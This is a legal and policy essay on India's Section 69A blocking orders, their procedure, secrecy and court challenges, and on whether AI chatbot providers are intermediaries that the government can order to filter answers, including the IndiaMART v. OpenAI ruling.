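# India's Section 69A blocking orders as a precedent for government-ordered filtering of AI outputs

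## What Section 69A allows and how an order is made

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 lets the central government order internet companies to block online content. Parliament added it in a 2008 amendment. In 2009 the government issued rules for the procedure, usually called the Blocking Rules, one of which makes the whole process confidential. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issues the orders.

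A blocking order under Section 69A can cover a single post or a whole account. In May 2026, the social network X withheld the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical political movement then four days old, from users in India. X acted on a government order, according to *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* by SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group that is challenging the Blocking Rules in court. Such orders have become common. *Section 69A IT Act and the expanding architecture of digital censorship*, a 2026 Bar & Bench column by two doctoral scholars of law, gives figures of roughly 6,000 orders a year from 2018 to October 2023, 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025.

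### The words of the section

*Section 69A*, in the Income Tax Department's official online copy, has three sub-sections, and the first contains the blocking power. That sub-section allows the central government, or an officer it has specially authorised, to direct "any agency of the Government or intermediary" to block public access to "any information generated, transmitted, received, stored or hosted in any computer ...". The government or officer must first be satisfied that blocking is "necessary or expedient", and must record the reasons in writing.

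The permitted grounds form a closed list:

- the sovereignty and integrity of India
- the defence of India
- the security of the State
- friendly relations with foreign States
- public order
- preventing incitement to a cognizable offence (one for which police may arrest without a warrant) "relating to above"

The sixth ground covers only incitement to offences related to the other five, so incitement to an ordinary fraud would not qualify. Defamation, obscenity and falsehood are not grounds in themselves, though officials can try to justify blocking a false or obscene post on the ground of public order.

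Under Section 69A, the government can order material blocked "for access by the public". This differs from deletion because the company may keep the material, and people outside India may still see it. The section lets the government direct only government agencies and intermediaries, so it gives no power to direct the person who wrote the post.

The Income Tax Department's *Section 2* sets out the Act's definitions. An intermediary is anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or who provides any service with respect to that record. The definition's examples include telecom and internet service providers, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. An originator is a person who "sends, generates, stores or transmits any electronic message" or causes someone else to do so, but the definition expressly excludes intermediaries.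 When a user posts a video on a social network, the user is the originator and the network is the intermediary.

The definitions of intermediary and originator both include storing and transmitting, so the two roles differ mainly in the phrase "on behalf of another person". The test applies record by record, because the definition of an intermediary begins "with respect to any particular electronic records". A company can therefore be an intermediary for its users' posts and an originator for the announcements on its own blog. The Act defines "information" very broadly, to include data, text, images, sound, voice, computer programmes, software and databases.

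The penalty in the third sub-section applies only to intermediaries. An intermediary that fails to comply with a direction faces up to seven years in prison and a fine.

### From request to order

The second sub-section leaves "procedure and safeguards" to rules, which the government published on 27 October 2009. Indian Kanoon (*Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking for Access of Information*, 2009) and the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, both host the text. Civil servants make every decision under the sixteen rules except those made by a court.

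Ordinarily, a blocking order starts with a request from a government body. Each central ministry, state government and union territory, and any central agency the government has notified for the purpose, appoints a nodal officer to send its requests. These go to the Designated Officer, a central official of at least Joint Secretary rank who handles them and issues the directions. Members of the public can complain to a nodal officer but not directly to the Designated Officer. The body that receives a complaint must be satisfied that action is needed on one of the listed grounds before sending a request.

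The nodal officer then fills in a standard form, which has spaces for the web address, IP address, hyperlink, server and name of the intermediary, and a tick box for the ground for blocking. The officer also attaches a screenshot or printout of the offending material. The form thus requires material that already exists and that an official has seen, usually at a known location.

The matter then goes to a committee, which the Designated Officer chairs under Rule 7. Its other members come from the ministries of Law and Justice, Home Affairs, and Information and Broadcasting, and from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, the government's cyber-security agency. Before the committee meets, the Designated Officer must use "all reasonable efforts" to identify the "person or intermediary" hosting the material. If successful, the officer sends them a notice setting a date to appear and reply,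 at least forty-eight hours after the notice arrives. Foreign companies also get a notice with a stated deadline. If nobody responds, the committee proceeds with the information it has.

The "or" in that phrase lets officials notify only the platform and not the person who wrote the post. SFLC.in says they invariably do this, even when there is no emergency, and has asked the Supreme Court to strike the rule down or to read the "or" as "and". A platform may have little reason to argue for one user's post, and it may know nothing about the facts behind it.

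Under Rule 8, the committee decides whether the request falls within Section 69A and whether blocking is justifiable. The Designated Officer sends the committee's written recommendation to the Secretary of the Department of Information Technology, a post now held by MeitY's most senior civil servant. If the Secretary approves, the Designated Officer directs the agency or intermediary to block the material within a stated time. If the Secretary refuses, the Designated Officer informs the nodal officer. The process should take no more than seven working days from receipt of the request. Every intermediary must have at least one person to receive directions and acknowledge them within two hours.

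So far, only one ministry has been able to give that final approval. In March 2026, the government was discussing an amendment that would let several others, including Home Affairs, External Affairs and Defence, issue blocking orders themselves, according to an Indian Express report relayed in The Wire's *Soon several ministries could get power to issue content blocking orders*.

### Emergencies and court orders

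Rule 9 covers cases in which "no delay is acceptable". The Designated Officer examines the request alone and sends a written recommendation to the Secretary. After recording reasons, the Secretary may order immediate blocking as an interim measure, without a hearing. The Designated Officer must bring the request before the committee within forty-eight hours. The Secretary then makes a final order. If that order rejects the request, the Secretary must revoke the interim direction and the material is unblocked.

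The emergency route postpones the committee's scrutiny by up to two days. It is less clear whether the hearing still takes place. Rule 9 requires the committee to consider the request and make a recommendation, but does not expressly require anyone to notify the host at that stage. One can argue that Rule 8 applies once the committee takes up the case. Counsel for the Cockroach Janta Party's founder made roughly that argument before the Delhi High Court in May 2026, but the court did not comment on it.

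Outsiders cannot easily establish how often the government uses Rule 9. An analysis published on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional scholarship, concludes that in most of the recent account blockings it examined, the government chose this emergency provision to avoid notice and a hearing. That motive is an inference. If the pattern holds beyond those cases, the exception has replaced the ordinary procedure for at least one important kind of order.

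The emergency rule allows interim directions to "identified or identifiable persons or intermediary" in control of the computer resource, but the Act mentions only agencies and intermediaries. Rules made under a statute normally cannot expand the power that statute grants, so the word "persons" is a weak basis for ordering anyone who is not an intermediary.

A competent Indian court can also order blocking. Under Rule 10, the Designated Officer then immediately submits a certified copy of the order to the Secretary and does what the court has directed. The rule does not provide for a committee stage, because a judge has already decided the matter.

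### Review and confidentiality

A separate Review Committee must meet at least once every two months and record whether the directions comply with Section 69A. It may set aside any direction it finds does not comply and order the material unblocked. The Blocking Rules use the same committee as India's telephone-interception rules. *The 2009 Rules*, Everything TMT's online guide to Indian technology law, lists its members as the Cabinet Secretary, who chairs it, and the secretaries responsible for legal affairs and telecommunications. All three are serving officials of the government whose orders they review. At the 2025 rate, a committee meeting every two months would have about four thousand orders to review at each meeting.

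The Designated Officer keeps a complete record of requests and the action taken on them in a database and a register, which outsiders have no right under the Rules to inspect. Rule 16 requires "strict confidentiality" for "all the requests and complaints received and actions taken thereof". It makes no exception for the author of the blocked material, sets no date on which the secrecy ends, and does not require an official to find first that disclosure would do harm. The government has relied on it to withhold orders even from the people whose accounts the orders block.

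### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

India's Supreme Court ruled on both Section 69A and the Blocking Rules in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015. The case is known mainly because the Court struck down Section 66A of the same Act, a criminal provision on offensive online messages, as vague and overbroad. The Court upheld Section 69A, which it regarded as narrowly drawn and accompanied by procedural safeguards, according to Verfassungsblog's summary of the judgment.

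Article 19 of the Constitution protects freedom of speech and lists exhaustively the purposes for which the state may restrict it, so a blocking power with its own short list of grounds was much easier to defend than a ban on causing annoyance. According to Bar & Bench, the judgment relied on four safeguards: written reasons, a hearing, examination by the inter-departmental committee, and the possibility of going to court afterwards. The judges also took the "person" in Rule 8 to mean the originator, whom the committee should hear if officials can identify them. This reading is hard to reconcile with the practice SFLC.in describes.

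The Bar & Bench column calls the result a conditional upholding. It argues that the Court approved a power limited by working safeguards, so the constitutional question is open again if those safeguards have stopped working. The argument has some force, particularly on written reasons, because reasons help a person challenge an order only if that person, or at least a judge, gets to read them. But the government can answer that the Court upheld the Blocking Rules as well as the section, and those rules already included the emergency route and the confidentiality clause. A challenger would probably do better to attack how officials use Rules 9 and 16 than to argue that *Shreya Singhal* never approved them.

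The column raises another point that the Court did not examine. Section 69A allows blocking where it is "necessary or expedient", and the two words set very different standards. "Necessary" suggests that no milder measure would do, while "expedient" suggests convenience, which is not among the constitutional grounds for restricting speech. If "expedient" has its ordinary meaning, the section is wider than the Court described.

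### Blocking orders and takedown notices

Section 79 of the same Act gives intermediaries safe harbour. Under the text in UNODC's *Section 79*, a United Nations copy of the provision, an intermediary is not liable for third-party material that it hosts or makes available if it meets certain conditions. The immunity covers only other people's content, and it may soon narrow. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) describes proposed changes that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote.

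The government also relies on safe harbour when it issues takedown notices, which news reports often confuse with blocking orders. A takedown notice, under Section 79(3)(b), informs an intermediary that some content is unlawful. An intermediary that ignores it risks losing safe harbour and may have to answer for the content as if it were its own, whereas one that defies a blocking order commits an offence under Section 69A. Section 79 covers a broader category of unlawful content than the grounds specified in Section 69A, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). The senders also differ, since several central ministries and the state governments can use Section 79(3)(b), as Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) points out, many of them through a Home Ministry portal called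 Sahyog. The two now differ in secrecy as well. On 2 December 2026 the press reported a MeitY advisory asking platforms to show takedown notices to the users affected, and Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that it does not cover blocking orders.

### The question for AI

Parliament wrote Section 69A for material that one person puts online and another person's computers carry. A chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it, and the company that runs the service, the AI provider, may not be carrying it on anyone else's behalf. A government that wants an AI provider to keep certain answers from the public is asking for output filtering, which is any technical measure, inside the model or around it, that stops an AI service from giving certain answers.

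Few authors have asked directly whether Section 69A covers AI outputs. Most of the relevant arguments come from ministries, courts, companies and civil-liberties groups writing about blocking powers or the legal status of AI services. Both subjects bear on whether India's practice under Section 69A, in which officials issue confidential orders on a short list of grounds, offers a precedent for governments that want AI providers to suppress certain answers.

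## Three views on whether the power extends to AI answers

Published arguments about blocking powers and AI fall roughly into three groups. Indian ministers and officials say that existing law covers AI services. Critics of Section 69A see India's experience with it as a warning against giving a government the same power over chatbots. Other lawyers and campaigners think the comparison fails because a chatbot writes its own answers and so needs its own statute. The officials and critics have mostly discussed social media, so applying their arguments to chatbots involves some inference.

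### Existing law already covers AI

S. Krishnan, the Secretary of MeitY, must approve most blocking orders. He gave the clearest official account of Section 69A's purpose on 7 October 2025, at a workshop for departments that send notices to internet companies. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Prudent and Clear Exercise of Powers with Clarity* (2025), he said the section lets the government, "in its executive capacity", block content that threatens national security, public order or friendly relations with foreign States. Under Section 79, by contrast, the courts make the final decision, and he told departments not to draft takedown notices that look like blocking orders. He also asked them to use their powers cautiously, so that their decisions would withstand judicial scrutiny and respect fundamental rights.

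Krishnan defined the power by the kind of threat rather than the kind of service, though he was not talking about AI. A false story about a massacre that could start a riot is similarly dangerous whether people read it in a post or get it from a chatbot, and a government that can block the post will see little reason to leave the chatbot alone. The word "generated" in Section 69A gives this argument some support.

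Ministers have come close to saying this. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told Parliament in July 2026 that the Act is technology-neutral, though he added that a chatbot's status as an intermediary depends on its functions. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh's *Artificial Intelligence under India’s IT Rules* (2026) reports that the government had taken a similar line before, telling the upper house that India was "well-equipped" to deal with deepfakes under existing law and treating platforms offering AI services as intermediaries in its advisories. In a December release, the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that India's new AI guidelines relied on existing statutes, including the IT Act, and that the country did not need a general AI law at that stage. The Delhi High Court has also read the blocking power broadly. Jha's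 *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A* (2026) reports that the court held in a June 2026 case about the messaging service Telegram that "information" can include a whole application.

In December 2026, days after MeitY asked platforms to show takedown notices to users, an unnamed official ruled out a similar change for Section 69A blocking orders. The official said these orders concern national security and the government has "no intent or reason to reveal" them, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY exempts national security-related content blocks from takedown notice rule* (2026).

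Officials can plausibly defend keeping blocking orders secret, because publishing an order can tell a hostile group what the authorities know and draw attention to the material it blocks. Alt News (2026) reports that the cartoonist Satish Acharya, two of whose cartoons X withheld in March 2026 on government orders, says attempts to suppress cartoons often multiply their audience. He meant this as a reason not to block, but an official could equally take it as a reason to block quietly. Officials can defend acting quickly on similar grounds, because a rumour can do its damage in an afternoon, before a committee could hear from its author.

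Officials also expect a company that earns money from Indian users to obey Indian law, whatever its product. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that technology companies must bear significant responsibility for preventing harm from AI (Free Press Journal, *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*, 2026). Krishnan had complained in July that many providers of virtual private networks, which let users get around blocks, serve Indians from abroad without registering. He also said that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Kumar (2026) reports both remarks in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. The app request suggests that when a product causes harm in India, the government turns to whichever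 company can cut off access to it, although neither example involves a chatbot.

The official view may benefit more from going unchallenged than from any of its legal arguments. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh doubt that stand-alone chatbots are intermediaries, but they expect neither the government nor the companies to raise the point against each other. A company that raised it would risk its own safe harbour, and the government would undermine its own rules. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh are discussing India's 2026 rules on AI-generated images, audio and video, but companies probably face at least as much pressure to comply with blocking orders, because defying one is a crime.

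However, a habit of compliance would not make the legal reading correct. Calling the statute "technology-neutral" also doesn't settle whether it covers AI answers, because a technology-neutral statute can still apply only to companies that handle other people's records.

### India's practice is a warning

SFLC.in, X Corp, several legal scholars and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, have all criticised how the government blocks content. They mainly argue that officials no longer follow the safeguards the Supreme Court relied on. If they are right, extending the power to AI would extend these defects too. Few of these critics draw that conclusion. Bar and Bench's *Twin amendments to India’s IT Rules* comes closer than most, because it treats new rules on AI labelling and content removal as a joint threat to free speech.

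Apar Gupta, the foundation's founder-director, told Alt News that in several of its cases officials did not even send hearing notices to the people affected. He also argued that the government can defend blocking satire only on grounds of public order or incitement, and that both require a close link to violence or disorder. It is hard to see such a link in the posts Alt News collected in March 2026. One user shared a news report about spending on the Prime Minister's foreign visits and called it "totally useless". An academic wrote that X had withheld an earlier post, and X then withheld the new one too. Alt News compares these cases with Krishnan's account of the section and concludes that officials have departed from the section's stated purpose.

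These examples are not representative, because they come from users who learned from X that it had withheld their posts and chose to publicise it. People whose posts really did incite violence are less likely to do that. The examples show that officials have used the power against mild criticism, but not how often. A breakdown of orders by legal ground would help, and the government could probably publish one without revealing any individual order.

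*Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period a year earlier. These figures show the scale of restriction but not the reasons for it. The total counts items rather than orders, so it can't be compared directly with the number of blocking orders.

Some of these problems would probably get worse with AI. When X withholds a post, the author often gets an automated message and can complain in public, but a chatbot's answer has no outside author to notify. Users might also attribute a refusal to the company's own policy, often with good reason. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites the organisation's February 2024 review of six leading AI systems, which found that broad and vague company rules often led to undue restrictions. By April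 2025, some models had become more open.

Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) objects that blocking a whole account restricts posts the user has not yet written. An order telling an AI provider to stop its chatbot from discussing a subject would likewise restrict answers before they are written, and it would apply to every user who asked.

The courts have not settled whether the safeguards have failed. In a case brought by X, the Karnataka High Court upheld orders against entire accounts, accepted Rule 16 as grounds for withholding detailed reasons, and held that notice to the platform was enough. According to Verfassungsblog, this departs from the Supreme Court's narrower reading. A later High Court ruling held instead that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). A petition against Rules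 9 and 16 was before the Supreme Court in March 2026.

Even if the critics are right, a government could fix most of the defects they identify. The two scholars writing in Bar & Bench accept that secrecy is sometimes proper in security matters. They would keep an order confidential only where the Designated Officer certifies in writing that disclosure would harm a specific security or law-enforcement interest, and a judge checks that claim in private. Otherwise, the affected person would learn of the order, its legal ground, and enough of the facts to challenge it. An emergency order would lapse if no hearing followed. Another country could copy India's short list of grounds and add these protections, which would answer much of the criticism.

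X is not outright opposed either. In its case over the Sahyog portal, it asked the court to declare that the power to order blocking comes from Section 69A and not from Section 79(3)(b), according to Creative First. X relied on Section 69A because blocking through takedown notices has even fewer safeguards, as Tech Policy Press explains.

### A chatbot needs its own statute

The legal argument for a separate statute starts from the definition of an intermediary, which Rajkotwala and Ghopesh read as requiring a record that exists before the company acts on it. When a user tags X's built-in chatbot, Grok, under someone's post, the reply at least relates to a post that X already carries for another person. But a question typed into a stand-alone chatbot serves mainly to produce the answer. If such a question counted as the record, Rajkotwala and Ghopesh argue, almost any system that processes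 user input could claim to be an intermediary.

Others raise a similar doubt by asking who controls the answer. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* points out that the user supplies the prompt, but the company controls the model's configuration, training data and filters. In *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, the lawyer Madhavi Divan asks whether image-generating systems should count as publishers. In 2025 the government's advisory committee on AI governance recommended clarifying how the Act classifies such systems, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* reports that the Calcutta High Court called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial in a case between the online marketplace IndiaMART and OpenAI.

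Vaishnaw made the most prominent call for a new law. According to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, he told a news agency in June 2026 that India needed a new statute because "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. Azdhan (2026) notes in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* that this reversed both MeitY's position and Vaishnaw's own 2023 parliamentary reply.

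In July, Kumar reports, Krishnan said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, but "We may need to make a new law". A few days later he announced that drafting would begin. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

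In the interview where he called for a law, Vaishnaw also said the government had already done "certain things" under the IT Act, so his call should not be read as an admission that Section 69A cannot reach chatbots. The subjects announced for the consultation paper include AI safety, deepfakes, psychological risks and skills, according to the Free Press Journal. Blocking powers are not among them, and the minister has not said whether his law would limit or increase the government's control over AI answers.

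The Internet Freedom Foundation has made more specific proposals. They followed an episode in which people used Grok to create sexualised images of women and children, and MeitY responded with a notice to X about its duties as a platform. Two of the foundation's lawyers, Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle*, argue that the ministry could act only because Grok sits inside a social network. A stand-alone chatbot causing the same harm might fall outside the Act altogether. They call for an open public consultation on AI regulation that goes beyond the Act. Together with the foundation's recommendations in Supreme Court Observer, their proposals are:

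- safety by design, meaning that developers build in protections before release
- mandatory red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful material
- standards such as C2PA for labelling AI-generated content, so that others can trace and remove it
- action on abusive images in training data, and investment in tools that detect and report them
- a regulator with the power of "algorithmic disgorgement", which generally means forcing a company to delete a model, for systems that are fundamentally unsafe and cause great harm by generating abusive images

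A company would have to meet most of these rules before anyone had asked its model a question, and they could apply to every developer under a published standard. A blocking request, by contrast, concerns particular material that already exists. Others, including Sam Gregory, executive director of the human-rights organisation WITNESS, have made the same general point about regulating the wrong stage. "We cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries," says Gregory, whose organisation wants India to adopt a dedicated framework for AI transparency.

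However, the foundation's proposals deal with a fairly easy case. Testers can check whether a model will produce sexual images of a child, and nearly everyone agrees that it should not. They would find it much harder to check whether an answer about Kashmir threatens public order, and the foundation does not ask them to. If Parliament wrote a design duty that covered unlawful answers in general, companies might filter political answers in advance to be safe, and users would have no official order to challenge. A separate statute could therefore lead to more suppression than Section 69A does, depending on its terms.

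### Where the views overlap

Many of the people involved hold more than one of these views. About a month after his senior minister called for a new law, Prasada told Parliament that the Act was technology-neutral. The two statements are compatible if the government thinks the Act covers some AI services, or some of their functions, and wants a new law for the rest.

The Internet Freedom Foundation criticises Section 69A and wants binding rules for AI. It also maintains that MeitY has no power under the Act to issue general advisories, Supreme Court Observer reports, so it disputes part of what the ministry already does with AI companies. Its criticism of Section 69A and its support for binding rules are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions about stand-alone chatbots, which may fall outside the Act. The foundation regrets this possible gap because it leaves victims of abusive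 images with less protection, but the same gap might keep political answers beyond the reach of a confidential blocking order.

Critics of blocking could therefore both gain and lose from a ruling that AI providers are not intermediaries. Such a ruling would weaken the case for serving providers with Section 69A orders, but it would also remove their safe harbour. A company that is liable for everything its model writes has a strong reason to make the model avoid contentious subjects.

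### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about what India ought to do, and evidence will not settle that. Much of it depends on narrower questions of law and fact:

- **Is an AI provider an intermediary for answers that its own model writes?** Officials need the answer to be yes, at least for some services. Advocates of a separate statute think it is usually no for stand-alone chatbots.
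- **Can an order cover material that does not exist yet?** The word "generated" helps the government, but the standard request form assumes existing material.
- **Can a company suppress one answer without suppressing lawful ones nearby?** If it cannot, over-blocking would be much harder to avoid than it is with a single web page, and the short list of grounds would protect less speech than it appears to.
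- **What do officials actually use blocking orders for?** Krishnan's description and the posts collected by Alt News could both be accurate for different parts of the total, and Rule 16 makes it hard to find out how large each part is.
- **Would anyone learn of an order to an AI provider in time to challenge it?** The defence of secrecy is much weaker if no user, and no judge, ever has occasion to examine the order.
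- **Does the government need a blocking order at all?** A company that fears losing safe harbour may change its model's answers after an advisory or a phone call, in which case the limits in Section 69A would hardly matter.

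## Whether an AI provider can be served with an order

The central government can issue a blocking order only to a government agency or an intermediary. If a government agency runs a chatbot, officials can order the agency to block answers regardless of the chatbot's legal status. They can order a private company such as OpenAI to do so only if it counts as an intermediary for the answers its model writes. In May 2026 the Calcutta High Court said provisionally that OpenAI probably does not count as one.

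### The two definitions

The Income Tax Department's *Definitions*, its online copy of Section 2, contains both terms. The comparison below includes their consequences under Sections 69A and 79.

| | Intermediary, Section 2(1)(w) | Originator, Section 2(1)(za) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Receives, stores or transmits a record, or provides "any service" relating to it | Sends, generates, stores or transmits a message, or causes this to happen |
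| On whose behalf | Another person's | Not specified |
| Examples in the text | Internet providers, web hosts, search engines and others | None |
| Exclusions | None | Intermediaries |
| Direct blocking order | Yes | Not provided for |
| Safe harbour | For third-party content, on conditions | No |

Only the definition of an originator includes generating. Section 69A covers information "generated" in a computer resource, but that word describes the material the government may block and does not widen the group of people the government may order to block it.

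Under the exclusion in the originator column, a company that generates messages is an originator only if it is not an intermediary for the same record. A court should therefore logically decide intermediary status first, and that decision depends largely on how broadly it reads "any service".

### Four kinds of AI service

A stand-alone chatbot that answers from its training looks most like an originator, because its answer does not come from an earlier record. *Unpacking MeitY's Proposed IT Rules Amendments* (Agrawal, 2025) treats the prompt and the output as separate records. On that view, a company can receive the prompt on the user's behalf without being an intermediary for the answer.

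The same chatbot may become an intermediary later in the conversation. Suppose a user pastes in a political pamphlet and asks for a Hindi translation. The pamphlet existed before the request, and translating it is a service relating to it. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh point out that the official guide to the United Nations model law on which India's Act is based mentions translation and formatting as services an intermediary can provide. The Delhi High Court has gone further, counting domain-name brokerage as an intermediary's service in one case and Amazon's warehousing and packaging in another. In both cases, though, the service related to something a third party had already created.

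AI providers also store users' conversations, and some let users publish them at a web address. A published conversation is much like any other hosted page, so the provider would probably be an intermediary for it.

A chatbot that searches the web is harder to classify, because Parliament named search engines as intermediaries. Its reply usually mixes links and quotations, which are other people's records, with a summary the model has written. The company could be an intermediary for the links and an originator for the summary. MeitY would then have a stronger case for ordering the company to stop linking to a page than for ordering it to stop describing the page's contents.

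Agrawal recounts that in *Google v. DRS Logistics*, the Delhi High Court denied Google safe harbour for its advertising programme. Software chose the advertisements automatically, but Google had designed and operated that software, so it was not a passive carrier. Agrawal thinks this reasoning applies more strongly to a system that writes new text. But the case is better authority on safe harbour than on Section 69A, since a company can fail the conditions for immunity and still be an intermediary.

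The case for intermediary status is strongest for chatbots built into a larger platform, at least when they respond to content already on it. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh make the same argument for Grok's replies to posts on X and for Amazon's assistant Rufus, which answers questions about a seller's existing listing. The argument is weaker if the reply contains an invented accusation that comes from neither the post nor the user's instructions, because the company then looks more like a publisher. It also doesn't cover a user who opens Grok separately and asks about something unrelated to any post.

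The last case is a firm that reaches a model through another company's interface. A travel agency, for example, might offer a chatbot under its own name but send every question to OpenAI's model and pass the answer back. The agency seems to act as an intermediary, because it transmits a record that another company's system generated. But it also chose the model, probably wrote standing instructions for it, and presents the answers as its own service.

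A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, argues that a platform keeps its intermediary status if it merely gives access to an AI tool that someone else develops and operates, but may become a publisher or originator if it builds in its own AI. The travel agency falls somewhere between the two. Since 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, has held the firms it regulates solely responsible for the AI tools they use, including those they buy from others. That rule does not define an intermediary under the IT Act, but it shows that regulators need not excuse a firm because a supplier's model wrote the output.

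An order to the travel agency would affect one chatbot, while an order to the model's developer could affect every product built on the model. *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a MeitY committee drafted in 2025, recommends amending the Act to define the roles of developers, deployers and users.

### IndiaMART v. OpenAI

In December 2025 IndiaMART, an online marketplace where businesses buy from one another, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court, alleging that ChatGPT was suppressing links to its site. According to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a law-firm note on the case, IndiaMART said users who asked for products from its marketplace got links to the sellers' own websites instead.

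OpenAI acknowledged withholding the links and said IndiaMART appeared on the US Trade Representative's 2024 list of "notorious markets" for intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that the list had no legal force in India, and that ChatGPT still linked to other marketplaces on it, including Taobao and Shopee. OpenAI had adopted the US government's list as its own policy and, as far as the accounts of the case show, the US government had not ordered it to do so.

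IndiaMART wanted ChatGPT to count as an intermediary because, it argued, India's IT Rules forbid intermediaries to discriminate against users or platforms. Sourav reports in *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act* that OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is an originator, because it independently generates responses with a language model rather than merely hosting or transmitting other people's content.

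This reversed the positions Rajkotwala and Ghopesh expected in private lawsuits, where companies would defend their intermediary status, since safe harbour depends on it, and claimants would attack it. OpenAI did not need safe harbour here because IndiaMART was complaining about missing links, not unlawful content. If someone sues over a defamatory answer, OpenAI will have more reason to call itself an intermediary, and the claimant will presumably quote OpenAI's argument from Calcutta.

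The Calcutta High Court initially found that IndiaMART had a strong prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound before trial, and accepted that continued exclusion from ChatGPT's answers could cause it commercial harm, according to Bar and Bench's *"Strong case": Calcutta High Court in IndiaMART suit against OpenAI*. On 20 May 2026, however, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show IndiaMART's links while the suit continued. He found no law or contract that entitled IndiaMART to appear in ChatGPT's answers as it wished, and noted that IndiaMART had itself blocked ChatGPT from collecting data from its site.

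Justice Kapur contrasted ChatGPT with a search engine, which finds and ranks existing pages. ChatGPT produces new text, code and images, so he provisionally classified it as an originator and called it "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". He left the final classification for trial, after technical and expert evidence. He also said Parliament should create a separate liability scheme for AI that divides responsibility between developers and users according to how much control each has.

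An AI provider could cite the ruling to resist a blocking order, but it is a weak precedent. The finding that ChatGPT is not an intermediary is provisional, and the judge did not need it to decide the application, since he held that IndiaMART would have lost even if ChatGPT were one. The suit also concerned a company's duty to include links, not the government's power under Section 69A to have material removed. A judge hearing a national-security case might be less willing to leave the largest AI services outside the section.

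### Whether the prompt makes the answer the user's

According to Outlook India, Prasada made his July statement that a chatbot's status depends on its functions in a written reply to Manish Tewari, an MP who had asked whether chatbots were intermediaries. Prasada did not classify them either way. His reply is consistent with the Calcutta ruling, because a court could accept his test and still find that ChatGPT's function is to originate content. It also leaves officials free to treat a particular service as an intermediary when they want to send it an order.

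Officials could best justify serving an AI provider with an order by treating the AI's answer as the user's content. ChatGPT writes only when someone instructs it, so arguably the intention comes from the user and the company only supplies the machine. Justice Kapur was not persuaded by this argument at the provisional stage. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh find some support for it in the 2026 IT Rules, which describe AI tools as enabling or facilitating the creation of content. But, as Agrawal says, rules cannot change a definition in the Act.

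Section 11 of the Act, on attribution, supports the opposite conclusion. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 11 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a record is attributed to the originator if it came from a system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically". An AI company could therefore hardly escape responsibility by saying that no employee wrote the answer. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh reply that the guide to the model law limits this kind of attribution to messages sent without direct human involvement, and that a prompt is human involvement. Section 11 does not settle the question, because applying it requires already knowing who the originator is.

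The prompt argument also faces a difficulty in the definition of originator, which covers a person who causes a message to be sent or generated "to any other person". A user who asks a chatbot a question and is the only person to read the reply has not obviously sent anything to anyone else, whereas the company has sent the reply to the user.

Agrawal also sets out a different argument for treating developers as intermediaries, though he does not fully endorse it. Under this argument, a model's later outputs are beyond the developer's control because the model keeps learning from its users after release. This does not describe most commercial chatbots well. A company may use conversations to train a later version, but the company decides what goes into that training, and the model does not normally change its parameters as people talk to it.

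The prompt argument is stronger for some requests than for others. If a user dictates a false rumour and asks the chatbot to turn it into a poem, most of the objectionable content comes from the user. If the user asks what happened at a protest last week, the content comes almost entirely from the model and whatever sources it consults. A government that wants output filtering is likely to care a great deal about questions like the second, for which its claim that the provider is an intermediary looks weakest.

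### What follows from the classification

If AI providers are originators, MeitY has no clear power to order them to suppress an answer. A provider notified of a request could raise this objection before the examining committee, which must check the request against Section 69A(1) under Rule 8 of the Blocking Rules. If the committee rejected the objection, the provider could comply, go to a High Court, or refuse and risk prosecution. Because they could face a seven-year sentence, few executives would refuse based on a provisional ruling.

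An originator is protected from blocking orders but gives up safe harbour. That does not make every answer the government dislikes unlawful, because a claimant or prosecutor still has to find a law that the answer breaks, such as the law of defamation. An accurate but embarrassing answer about a neighbouring country might harm friendly relations, which is a ground for blocking, without breaking any law. The government could not then order an originator to block the answer, and could not easily punish the originator for giving it.

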